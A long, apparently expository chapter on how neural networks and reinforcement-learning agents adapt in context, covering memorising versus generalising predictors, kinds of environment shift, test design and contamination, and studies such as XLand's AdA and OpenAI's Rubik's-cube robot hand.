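An agent predicting tosses of a coin with a constant bias never has reason to abandon what it has inferred. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, therefore trained several types of network on sequences of 256 tosses in which the bias changed without warning. Optimal prediction then requires a prior over when the bias changes as well as over its values. For some such priors, an efficient algorithm can compute the optimal predictions exactly, and the networks generally came close to its performance when the test sequences followed the same prior as the training sequences.

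In one version, the changes came at regular intervals. The networks learned the interval and predicted each change perfectly, like the maze policy that only counts runs.

Genewein and colleagues then tested networks on sequences whose change points followed a different pattern. Networks trained on one of the priors performed almost exactly like the algorithm designed for that prior, so they shared its weaknesses. Another prior put a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half, then did the same for each half, and so on. Networks trained on it did slightly better on the new pattern than the exact algorithm. The networks that matched the algorithm most closely on familiar sequences seemed the least robust on the new ones. Apparently, a network can generalise better because it is not optimal on its training tasks.

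### Memorising and generalising predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this effect systematically in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which can draw on every earlier item in the input. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network was given up to 16 examples, each with an input $x$, also eight numbers, and an output $y=w^{\top}x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. It had to predict the output for each new input.

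Training used $M$ different tasks, $w_1,\dots,w_M$, which the experimenters drew once from a normal distribution and then kept. The examples were always fresh, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the sequences. If the only possible tasks are those $M$, the optimal estimate of $w$ is

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w_i^{\top}x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

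This *memorising predictor* weights each stored task by how well it fits the examples seen so far. It is the two-coin predictor with $M$ coins. If $w$ can be any draw from the normal distribution, the optimal estimate is instead

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=\big(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, $y$ lists their outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. This *generalising predictor* is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits $w$ to the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero. It has no list of tasks.

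For any finite $M$, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so by the argument of Ortega and colleagues a fully trained network should match it. With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks did match it, performing close to optimally on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved away from the memorising predictor's and towards those of ridge regression. A network trained on 32,768 tasks performed as well as ridge regression even on new tasks midway between two training tasks, where the memorising predictor still failed.

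Raventós and colleagues located a *task-diversity threshold* by giving the networks more training sequences without adding any tasks. Below the threshold, extra sequences brought the networks' predictions closer to those of the memorising predictor. Above it, extra sequences brought the predictions closer to those of ridge regression, even though the networks could have achieved a lower training loss. The threshold lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000).

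Raventós and colleagues found that the networks outperformed a memorising predictor on new tasks, even when each task the predictor had stored was blurred by the best possible amount. This suggests that the networks had not simply stored so many tasks that they blurred together.

The threshold depends on the whole set-up. For a smaller transformer it lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and it roughly doubled each time the hidden list grew, from 8 to 16 and then to 32 numbers. A training penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how many tasks a language model or a robot would need. The broader finding is that more data can make a network more specialised if the number of tasks stays small.

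### Why networks change from one predictor to the other

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorising predictor fits the training tasks better, but it has to store every one of them. The generalising predictor needs only a short rule. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, in which the memorising predictor has weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and

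$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss. The two $K$s measure complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

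Early in training $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the loss term can overtake it and the network starts to memorise. This explains *transient generalisation*, in which a network first copes with new tasks but loses the ability with further training. With more tasks, $K_{\text{mem}}$ rises and $\Delta L$ shrinks, so the network generalises for longer. In experiments with linear regression, a classification task and the prediction of balls drawn from urns, the formula's weights correlated at 0.98 or higher with the networks' measured positions between the two predictors. The formula still only describes behaviour, using fitted constants, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed file size is a crude measure of complexity for a transformer.

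The results of the urn experiments also differ from those of Raventós and colleagues when there are many training tasks. Networks in the urn experiments kept drifting slowly towards memorising, whereas Raventós and colleagues found movement only towards the generalising predictor. The time to memorise grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, so this drift could easily go unnoticed in a training run of ordinary length.

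Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, offer a mechanical explanation. They trained a small transformer to label items, which it could do either by storing the labels of all training items in its weights or by copying the right label from an example in the input. The parts of the network that stored and copied labels learned largely independently, but both were driven by the remaining error. With few items, storage finished first and left too little error for copying to develop. With more than about 10,000 items, storage was slow enough for copying to develop first. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random starting weights ended up either storing or copying, with little in between. This suggests that the outcome depends more on which part learns first than on a lack of storage space, though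 Nguyen and Reddy note that other network designs may run out of space instead.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) observed both constraints in one experiment, reported in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by a fixed collection of Markov chains with ten possible symbols. In a Markov chain the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one, so a $10\times10$ table of probabilities describes each chain completely. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised the chains and never learned to generalise fully. With more, they generalised first, then memorised if training lasted long enough. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000 chains the networks would keep generalising indefinitely.

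Interventions on the networks support the idea that a race between generalising and memorising sets the lower threshold. This threshold roughly doubled when the experimenters slowed the learning of the generalising part, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing. The upper threshold seems to depend on the network's capacity, above all its limited ability to turn the identity of a chain back into the right probabilities.

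### A recognition circuit that generalises

Gibson and colleagues also traced which parts of the network produced its predictions, and found two different circuits. The generalising networks used an *induction head*, which needs no stored chains. Its first layer attaches to each symbol a record of the symbol before it. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves the symbols that followed them. If B followed A in three out of four earlier cases, the circuit predicts B after A with a probability of about three quarters.

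The memorising networks used what Gibson and colleagues call a *task recognition head*. This circuit encodes every pair of neighbouring symbols, averages the codes over the whole sequence into a *task vector*, and uses that vector and the current symbol to make the prediction. When the experimenters took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network was reading another's, the network predicted according to the first chain. The vectors appeared to encode how probable each stored chain was, as a Bayesian recogniser's belief would.

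The division between a circuit for learning and a circuit for recognition is not clean, because the recognition circuit can also generalise to unfamiliar chains. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that contained only the recognition circuit and could not form an induction head. It memorised the chains when trained on a few, but with a very large number of training chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers, it came close to the optimal generalising predictor on chains outside its training data. A full transformer behaved similarly when the experimenters prevented it from forming an induction head, provided its internal representation was wide enough.

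The same arrangement of parts can therefore recognise stored tasks or learn new ones, depending on what it learned in training. In a memorising network, the task vector works like a label for a stored chain, while in a generalising network it can encode the chain's transition probabilities. Finding a task vector inside an agent does not show that the agent knows only a fixed list of tasks.

The coin example shows why recognition and learning can be hard to distinguish. Like the two-coin predictor, the uniform predictor uses Bayes' rule to work out which of its known coins it is seeing, but its list contains every possible bias, so identifying the coin is the same as estimating its bias. Recognition and learning are easy to tell apart when the known tasks are few and dissimilar, but the distinction disappears as the known tasks fill the space of possible tasks. The two predictors still behave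 differently, because the one that knows only two coins fails on a coin with a third bias.

### Tasks outside the training range

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so the new tasks lay among ones the network had seen. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested transformers on tasks further from the training tasks. Their tasks were also linear rules, but the hidden vector $w$ had ten components and a fixed length of 1, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained transformers only on points within a certain angle of a chosen pole, then tested them on points all the way to the opposite pole.

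A Bayesian predictor with this training range as its prior cannot infer a task outside it. It can do no better than choose the nearest point inside, just as the two-coin predictor chose 0.8 for a coin with a bias of 0.6. The transformers did better, and even those trained only within 45 degrees of the pole beat the Bayesian predictor near the opposite pole. Transformers with training ranges of up to about 120 degrees still did worse outside the range than inside it, while those with wider ranges did about equally well everywhere. When Goddard and colleagues added noise to the outputs, this transition came at about 135 degrees. Changing the number of layers or dimensions did not move it.

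The extrapolation is smaller than it seems from the angles. In ten dimensions, points within 120 degrees of a pole make up about 94 per cent of the sphere, so the network has to extend its rule only to the last 6 per cent. In three dimensions, the same angle covers 75 per cent. At 90 degrees, every missing task is the opposite of a task in the range, so a network could solve it by reversing the sign of the outputs. The networks trained at 90 degrees did not fully do this.

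The networks' performance depended on both the number and the range of training tasks. Networks trained on too few tasks from a wide range did poorly even inside that range, while those trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks within it but failed elsewhere. This specialisation helped networks trained on a narrow range beat ordinary least squares, a general-purpose method, on tasks from that range when given only a few examples.

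Training on a broad range of tasks does not protect against every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs followed a new distribution, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the test vectors were at right angles to all the training vectors.

Training on more tasks can even make generalisation worse. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear regression. When training and test tasks varied in similar directions, the error fell as the number of training tasks grew. When they were poorly matched, adding training tasks could raise the error, because the network fitted more closely to a structure that the test tasks did not share. The formula's measure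 of this match also predicted the performance of ordinary transformers. The number of training tasks is therefore a poor predictor of generalisation unless one also knows how those tasks relate to the new ones.

### From prediction to action

Apart from the four gambling tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, all these experiments measured predictions. Unlike a predictor's outputs, an agent's choices affect what it observes next. Agents are also harder to train because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, the optimal policy is usually unknown, so training has to improve the policy while the agent is learning to infer its task. Other groups have trained agents on far larger collections of tasks, but in rich environments researchers usually cannot calculate the optimal policy for comparison.

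An acting agent's prior determines how long it goes on testing an option as well as what it concludes from the results. Suppose an agent can bet on heads with a coin of unknown bias or take another bet that pays with probability 0.3, and the coin lands tails five times in a row. If the agent's training contained only coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers, the probability that the coin is the better bet is now 1 in 1,025. If all biases were equally likely, it is still about 12 per cent. The agent with the two-coin prior therefore has much less reason to toss the coin again. If it stops and the true bias is 0.4, it gives up the better bet and never sees the heads that would have counted against its conclusion.

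## What counts as a new environment and what a fair test needs

The two-coin predictor does well on a coin with a bias of 0.8 and badly on one with a bias of 0.6, so an experimenter who tried only one of these coins would misjudge it. Tests of agents have the same problem, because the result depends on how the test environment differs from earlier ones. Such a difference is an *environment shift*, and it can be relative to what the agent has just experienced or to its training. When the food in a T-maze moves from left to right, the environment differs from what the robot has just experienced. But if training included the same move, the environment does not differ from training, so the robot can adapt to the change without generalising to anything new.

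### New values, new combinations and values outside the range

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the possible shifts from training with a simulated world in which friction and gravity vary. In some training environments gravity is 1 and friction lies between 0.5 and 1. In the others friction is 1 and gravity lies between 0.5 and 1. Test environments can then be new in three ways:

- *Interpolation* uses a new value inside the trained range, such as a friction of 0.73 with a gravity of 1, if training happened to skip 0.73.
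- *Combinatorial interpolation* puts familiar values together in a new way, such as friction and gravity both at 0.5.
- *Extrapolation* uses at least one value outside the trained range, such as a friction of 0.2.

In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) add that the test must not reuse any training environment, even where the training and test ranges overlap.

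Kirk and colleagues also define new combinations geometrically, as points inside the convex hull of the training environments, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. By that definition, their own example, with friction and gravity both at 0.5, would count as extrapolation, because its values add up to 1 and those of every point in the hull add up to at least 1.5. Comparing each value with its own training range avoids this problem.

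Some features, such as colour schemes, have no natural order, so no value lies between two others and a test can use only new combinations or entirely new values. Kirk and colleagues expect agents to find new numbers within the training range easiest, then new combinations of unordered features, then numbers outside the range, and entirely new unordered values hardest. Training can make any of these easier or harder. In the friction example, the agent never experiences low friction and low gravity together, so it cannot learn that the two can vary independently.

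Experimenters can classify a test in this way only if they control the individual features. In Procgen they control only the random seed, so testing on new levels shows whether an agent has merely memorised its training levels, but it can't easily show which kinds of change the agent can handle.

### Appearance, dynamics and reward

Shifts also differ in which part of the environment changes. In the T-maze, an experimenter could repaint the walls (a change of appearance), make the floor slippery (a change of dynamics), move the food (a change of reward) or start the robot somewhere else. The robot should behave the same way after the walls are repainted, but not after the food is moved. Whether it should change its behaviour on a slippery floor may depend on how badly it skids.

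Of the 55 collections of environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 varied the starting state and 29 the appearance, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. Rearranging or recolouring objects is easier than building an adjustable physics engine, so there were fewer tests of the changes most likely to require a new strategy. The agent also has to be able to detect a change of reward. If the reward is food, a robot that can neither see the food nor register eating it cannot adapt to the change.

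### The generalisation gap

Researchers often summarise such tests with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a policy's average return in the training environments and in the test environments:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

Suppose that in training the food is on the left for five runs and then on the right for five. In the test it starts on the right and moves to the left. The table gives the number of runs in which each policy finds food.

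| Policy | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left five times, then right five times | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Starts left, stays after finding food, changes arms after finding none | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Always turns left | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Turns at random (on average) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Ranking policies by the gap exposes the one that only counts runs, but it also places the two policies that learn nothing above the one that adapts. The adaptive policy has a gap of 1 because its first guess is now wrong, which makes the test slightly harder than the training. Its rule works as well as before. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly by test performance, with the gap as additional information.

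### New to the developers as well

A test environment can be new to an agent even if the agent's developers knew about it in advance. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a test of general ability should use situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Otherwise the developers can get a high score by building in their own knowledge or supplying enough training data. If the builders of a maze robot know that the test maze will have a third arm, they can add a third routine, and a robot that only switches between routines will pass.

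This can also happen on a much larger scale. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how it may have happened to the foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The foundation kept the official test puzzles private, but a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the training tasks may lie so close together that the model hardly needs to adapt during the test. As in the coin example, it is then hard to tell whether the model has learned a new task or recognised a familiar one.

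The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model correctly translated the numbers in a puzzle into colours, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This strongly suggests that the model's training included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that material.

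The foundation concludes that private test tasks must differ in kind from the published ones. For the games in its newer benchmark, it used a practical check. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined. This check can't measure how much the games differ from a model's training data. As *In-Context Learning for Robots* points out, when developers do not disclose that data, nobody else can be sure that a task is new to the model.

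### Why random variation may not test adaptation

Researchers often vary an environment's hidden physics randomly to test whether agents benefit from working out which physics they face. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agent may have almost nothing to work out in such an environment, either because the variations hardly differ in the places it visits or because its current state already reveals which physics applies.

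Smirnov and colleagues measure what is left to work out as *predictive headroom*. This is the improvement in the best possible prediction of the next state when the predictor learns the hidden context $c$ as well as the current state $s$ and action $a$. Let $T_c(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability of the next state $s'$ in context $c$. Without knowing $c$, the best prediction is

$$\bar T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_c P(c\mid s,a)\,T_c(s'\mid s,a),$$

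where $P(c\mid s,a)$ is the share of visits to $s$ with action $a$ that took place in context $c$. The headroom is the average difference in log loss between the two predictions:

$$H=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{T_c(s'\mid s,a)}{\bar T(s'\mid s,a)}\right]=I(c;s'\mid s,a).$$

The average covers the steps that the agent actually took. Information theorists call the quantity on the right conditional mutual information.

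Suppose a hidden wind pushes the agent one cell to the left throughout half of all episodes and one cell to the right throughout the other half. In a place that the agent reaches equally often under both winds, the best prediction without knowing the wind is even odds, and the headroom is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If nine out of ten visits to a place happen under the rightward wind, the headroom there is only 0.33, because the agent's location is itself evidence about the wind.

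In the experiment, an agent moved around a walled grid of six by six cells. Each episode had a hidden wind of random direction and strength. After every action, the wind could push the agent one cell along each axis unless a wall was in the way. Smirnov and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes of up to 256 random actions each and calculated the value of knowing the wind in three ways:

- They first counted every combination of position, direction and action equally and gave each wind its original probability. Knowing the wind was then worth 0.871.
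- When they instead weighted the combinations by how often they occurred, the value fell to 0.620. The wind makes less difference in some of the places the agent visits, for instance beside a wall that stops it from drifting further.
- When they also took account of which winds tended to bring the agent to each place, only 0.077 remained. This last figure is the predictive headroom.

The wind strongly affects the agent's movements, but an agent beside the right-hand wall can tell from its position that the wind probably blows to the right. It doesn't need to remember how it got there, so good predictions in this world are not evidence of in-context adaptation.

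Smirnov and colleagues then moved the agent to a random position and direction at regular intervals without changing the wind. In a new set of episodes, the headroom rose from 0.078 without these resets to 0.411 with a reset every ten steps and 0.723 with one every two steps. The agent's position had evidently been carrying information about the wind, though some of the increase may have occurred because the resets also changed which places the agent visited.

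A reset has to remove the evidence from every place it has accumulated. In another environment, one of four hidden corners pulled on a moving point. Resetting the point's position every ten steps raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, but resetting its velocity as well raised it to 0.473. Headroom can also be low because the context matters little. When Smirnov and colleagues replaced the wind with a hidden probability that actions would fail, the three figures were 0.062, 0.059 and 0.055.

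All these measurements used random actions and predictions one step ahead. A trained agent visits different states, so its headroom has to be measured separately. Headroom also doesn't account for reward, and knowing the wind may improve an agent's predictions without changing its best action.

A more direct check is to train some agents with access to the context and others without it, as Ndir and colleagues did. In one task, agents balanced a pole on a cart, and the time between steps varied between environments. Knowing the context brought no benefit, as agents earned a total of about 287,000 points over training without it and about 284,000 with it. In another task, agents drove a car up a steep hill with varying engine power, and the totals were about 1,700 without the context and 1.1 million with it. This check can mislead too. For a four-legged robot whose body weight varied, agents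 scored about −21,000 with the context and 58,000 without it. An agent may fail to make good use of the context, so its score is not a reliable upper limit on what adaptation could achieve.

### Changing one thing at a time

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, propose testing adaptation by changing one thing at a time and comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the change. If the change doesn't affect what the agent should do, as when an experimenter repaints the maze, behaviour should stay the same or change only in a predictable way. If the change does affect what the agent should do, as when the food moves, behaviour should change to match. Both halves are necessary because a robot that always turns left passes the first, and one that turns at random may seem to pass the second.

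Kim and Kim illustrate the idea with three ARC puzzles. In the first, coloured cells drop to the bottom of their columns. The second adds a grey background but keeps the rule, so a solver that has understood the first puzzle should still succeed. In the third, connected cells must drop together as one object, so the solver should change its answer. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which features matter. Swapping colours is harmless in some puzzles, but it changes the task if an object's colour determines what it does.

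Tests of this kind can expose failures that ordinary success rates don't show. *In-Context Learning for Robots* describes the LIBERO benchmark, in which a model can score highly without following instructions if the scene reveals which task to do. When experimenters gave models a different but feasible instruction in a familiar scene, the models often did the task they associated with that scene instead.

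The same approach works within an episode. The experimenter makes several copies of an agent with the same history and gives each copy different evidence. In Kim and Kim's example, the agent is playing a game and believes it can move a white handle but not a dark-grey one. One copy clicks on the dark-grey handle, and the two handles swap roles. That copy should revise its belief about the dark-grey handle and keep the rest. Another copy moves the white handle as expected, and a third clicks on an obstacle without moving either handle, so neither has reason to change its beliefs. A fourth copy gets no new evidence, which shows how much the agent's decisions vary anyway.

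An agent can also recover from a failure without learning anything from it, by guessing again. If each independent guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right, ten guesses give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Kim and Kim therefore ask experimenters to give all copies the same number of attempts and the same computing resources, or at least to report the differences. The T-maze experiment in *Evolving Spiking Networks with Variable Resistive Memories* allowed the robot 4,000 steps to find the reward after it moved. A robot that wandered until it reached the right place would also have solved the task. Only the fitness score, which depended on the total number of steps, would have distinguished it from a robot that searched efficiently.

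### Five criteria for an adaptive agent

These problems suggest five criteria for describing an adaptive agent. The example is again the maze robot that changes arms only after finding no food.

- *Breadth of shift* is the range of changes that the agent can handle. The robot can follow the food between two arms, whichever run the move comes after. It never looks in a third arm, and if the food starts on the left and changes arms after every run, the robot finds it only once in ten runs.
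- *Speed of adaptation* is the number of actions or attempts that the agent needs after a change. The robot needs one empty run.
- *Specificity* is the extent to which the agent changes its behaviour only when the evidence calls for it. If the left arm supplies food on 80 per cent of visits and the right arm never does, the robot leaves the left arm after every unlucky visit. Over many runs it finds food 67 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a robot that always stays on the left. Waiting for two empty runs in a row would raise its score to 75 per cent but delay its response to a real move by one run.
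- *Retention* is the use of earlier experience in later attempts. *In-Context Learning for Robots* measures it as $\Delta_n=S_n^{\text{keep}}-S_n^{\text{reset}}$, the success rate on attempt $n$ with the memory of earlier attempts minus the rate without it. If the food moves from left to right after five runs, a robot without memory turns left every time. The difference is therefore 0 for the first six runs and 1 from the seventh on.
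- *Cost* is what the agent uses up in order to adapt. The robot misses one meal each time the food moves, and the training that produced its rule is a further cost. The score in *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can do any amount of computing between moves without a penalty.

### What behaviour can show about mechanism

An agent that does well on all five criteria could still be using any of several mechanisms. The switch, the recogniser and the learner in the earlier maze made identical turns until the experimenter opened a third arm, and a switch with a third routine could have passed that test too. For any finite set of tests, someone could in principle write a table of responses that passes them all.

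Kim and Kim accept this objection. They treat adaptivity as a property of behaviour and claim only that controlled changes give stronger evidence of transfer and revision than a single successful run. This reply is reasonable because a well-chosen test can still rule out mechanisms. For example, a robot that learns to visit a third arm can't be choosing between two fixed routines for left and right. But two agents that behave identically in every test may behave differently in an untested environment. To predict what they would do there, researchers need evidence about their internal workings, such as the circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced in their transformers.

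## Agents trained on very many environments

The networks of Raventós and colleagues handled unfamiliar regression problems reliably only after training on thousands of others. Reinforcement-learning researchers have likewise trained agents to explore simulated worlds or control robots using many tasks, in some cases billions. Some of these agents can work out an unfamiliar task within minutes without any change to their weights, which is the best evidence from reinforcement learning for a general ability to adapt. But what they can adapt to depends closely on what their training contained.

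### XLand

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a *world* (the terrain, the movable objects and the starting positions), a *game* (one goal for each player) and the policies of any other players. The program builds goals from relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, joined with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. A player scores at every time step when its goal is true.

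The trained agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve. It also played a version of Capture the Flag well, although none of its 700,000 training games were of that kind. But the agent received its goal at the start of each task, and objects behaved the same way everywhere, so it mostly had to follow new instructions rather than discover how a new environment worked.

### Hidden rules and repeated trials

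Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules to XLand that the agent may have to discover. Each task has its own *production rules*, which determine what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. A task can hide a whole rule, one of the objects in it, or the relation that triggers it. If the goal is to hold an object that does not exist yet, the agent has to experiment to find out which objects produce it, and a wrong combination may use up something it needs. The possible worlds, goals and rules combine to give more than $10^{40}$ tasks.

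The agent, called AdA (for Adaptive Agent), gets several trials at the same task, each lasting between 10 and 40 seconds. After each trial the world returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory. The number of trials varied from one to six during training. The agent's weights stay fixed during testing, so any progress over the trials is in-context adaptation. AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a kind of transformer that stores its internal activity from earlier time steps and can use it when choosing an action. In the main experiment this memory covered the previous 1,800 time steps, or about four minutes.

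Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. The training program therefore kept an archive of tasks with high estimated *regret* and trained the agent on those. Regret is the amount by which the agent's return falls short of the best possible return. When the program found a new task with higher estimated regret than the lowest in the archive, it replaced that lowest task with the new one. The tasks grew more complex as the agent improved, although nobody had programmed the archive to favour complexity.

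AdA adapts in minutes, but learning to do so took 100 billion training steps, or more than a century of play at 30 steps a second.

### Comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks it had not trained on. Extra trials raised its score on more than 80 per cent of them. They also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written single-player tasks, which were chosen to be intuitive to people and to require different kinds of adaptation. Both improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few trials. In one task, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right one, then used the later trials to collect those objects by a more efficient route.

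The comparison is a better guide to the rate of improvement than to the final level of performance. Players reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. The scoring scale was also based on AdA, with 1 set to the reward it achieved after further training on the test tasks. To allow for these differences, Bauer and colleagues also plotted each group's scores relative to its own best result.

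AdA and the human players failed on different tasks. The players solved Spacer Tool, which requires using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA did not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The players failed a task that AdA solved, in which every rule was visible, probably because it required very precise control.

### What memory and task diversity contributed

Bauer and colleagues then varied one part of the system at a time, usually training each version only once because repeated runs had differed little. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt. When they gave it a way to look up stored past activity, it achieved most of the Transformer-XL's performance. Larger networks and longer memories also raised scores, especially when the agent had more trials.

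To measure the effect of task diversity, the researchers compared agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks with agents trained on a pool of 25 billion. The larger pool led to better scores on new tasks, especially those where the agent did worst. The larger of the two networks tested also benefited more from the larger pool, which suggests that large networks overfit more easily to a limited pool.

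Training also determined how long AdA kept adapting. When it was trained on episodes of up to six trials, it stopped improving after about 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained it on episodes of up to 24 trials and lengthened its memory to match, it kept improving in episodes that lasted over half an hour. Lengthening its memory without lengthening the training episodes did not help.

### New tasks or new combinations

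A pool of 25 billion tasks is a tiny fraction of the $10^{40}$ possible tasks, so AdA cannot have succeeded by storing each task separately. But the size of the space is a poor measure of how different the tasks are. The 2021 version of XLand had objects in three colours and four shapes, which gives twelve kinds of object and 66 pairs of different kinds. If each pair could turn into any of the twelve kinds, there would be 792 possible rules and about 82 million sets of three rules. An agent that has learned how such rules work in general can handle a set it has never seen by finding out which rules apply.

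The 30 hand-written tasks use the same language of goals and rules as the generated ones and are mainly new combinations of familiar elements. AdA's success on them counts as task learning, but a recogniser, like the uniform predictor in the coin example, should also succeed if its known tasks cover most of what the language can describe.

Spacer Tool suggests that AdA's ability covers fewer tasks than XLand can express. Bauer and colleagues could write the task in XLand's own terms, so the agent's limit seems to depend on how often training required something, not just on whether XLand could express it. However, AdA could use demonstrations, which its training never supplied. When a better-trained teacher controlled its body for the first trial, AdA scored higher in the later trials than without the demonstration, though still below the teacher. Early tests with human demonstrations had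 some striking successes, but the demonstrations could not overcome the limits set by the training tasks.

### Robots trained under randomised physics

No simulator reproduces friction, motors and delays exactly, so the real world is always somewhat new to a robot trained in simulation. Engineers often respond with *domain randomisation*, training the robot in many versions of the simulator with different physics. A policy without memory has to find one way of acting that works in all of them, while a policy with memory can infer from the results of its actions which version it is in and adjust to it. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes this kind of adaptation as task inference.

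OpenAI's robot hand was an early demonstration. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm that widened the range of the simulated physics as the policy improved. They first tested their policies on turning a plain block to a series of required positions, with 50 successes in a row counting as a perfect trial. In the table, entropy measures how widely the physics varied in training, and each figure for the real hand is an average over ten trials.

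| Training ranges | Entropy | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The automatic policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so diversity alone may not explain their rising scores. The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on manually set ranges and the one trained on "large" automatic ranges, because their training time and all other settings matched. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the one with more varied training did five times as well on the real hand.

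With the Rubik's cube, ordinary software planned the moves and the policy had to carry them out. A full scramble took 43 flips and face rotations, which is as hard as solving the cube. The best policy completed it in two of ten trials using a cube with built-in sensors, and in none of ten using cameras alone.

Akkaya and colleagues also looked for learning during the task. Over thousands of simulated trials, the policy's first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about four seconds each. When they erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip, it slowed down and then sped up again. This slowdown was smaller than the original delay because the cube was already in a good position, so part of the early improvement did not come from memory.

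A separate network, trained to read physical properties from the policy's memory, predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80 per cent accuracy. For the cube's mass, its accuracy was only 50 to 60 per cent, little better than guessing. Policies with wider training ranges held more information about size in their memory.

When the experimenters disabled a random joint partway through a trial, the policy only partly adapted and never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory may already have settled on a description of the intact hand, though the policy may have just needed more time.

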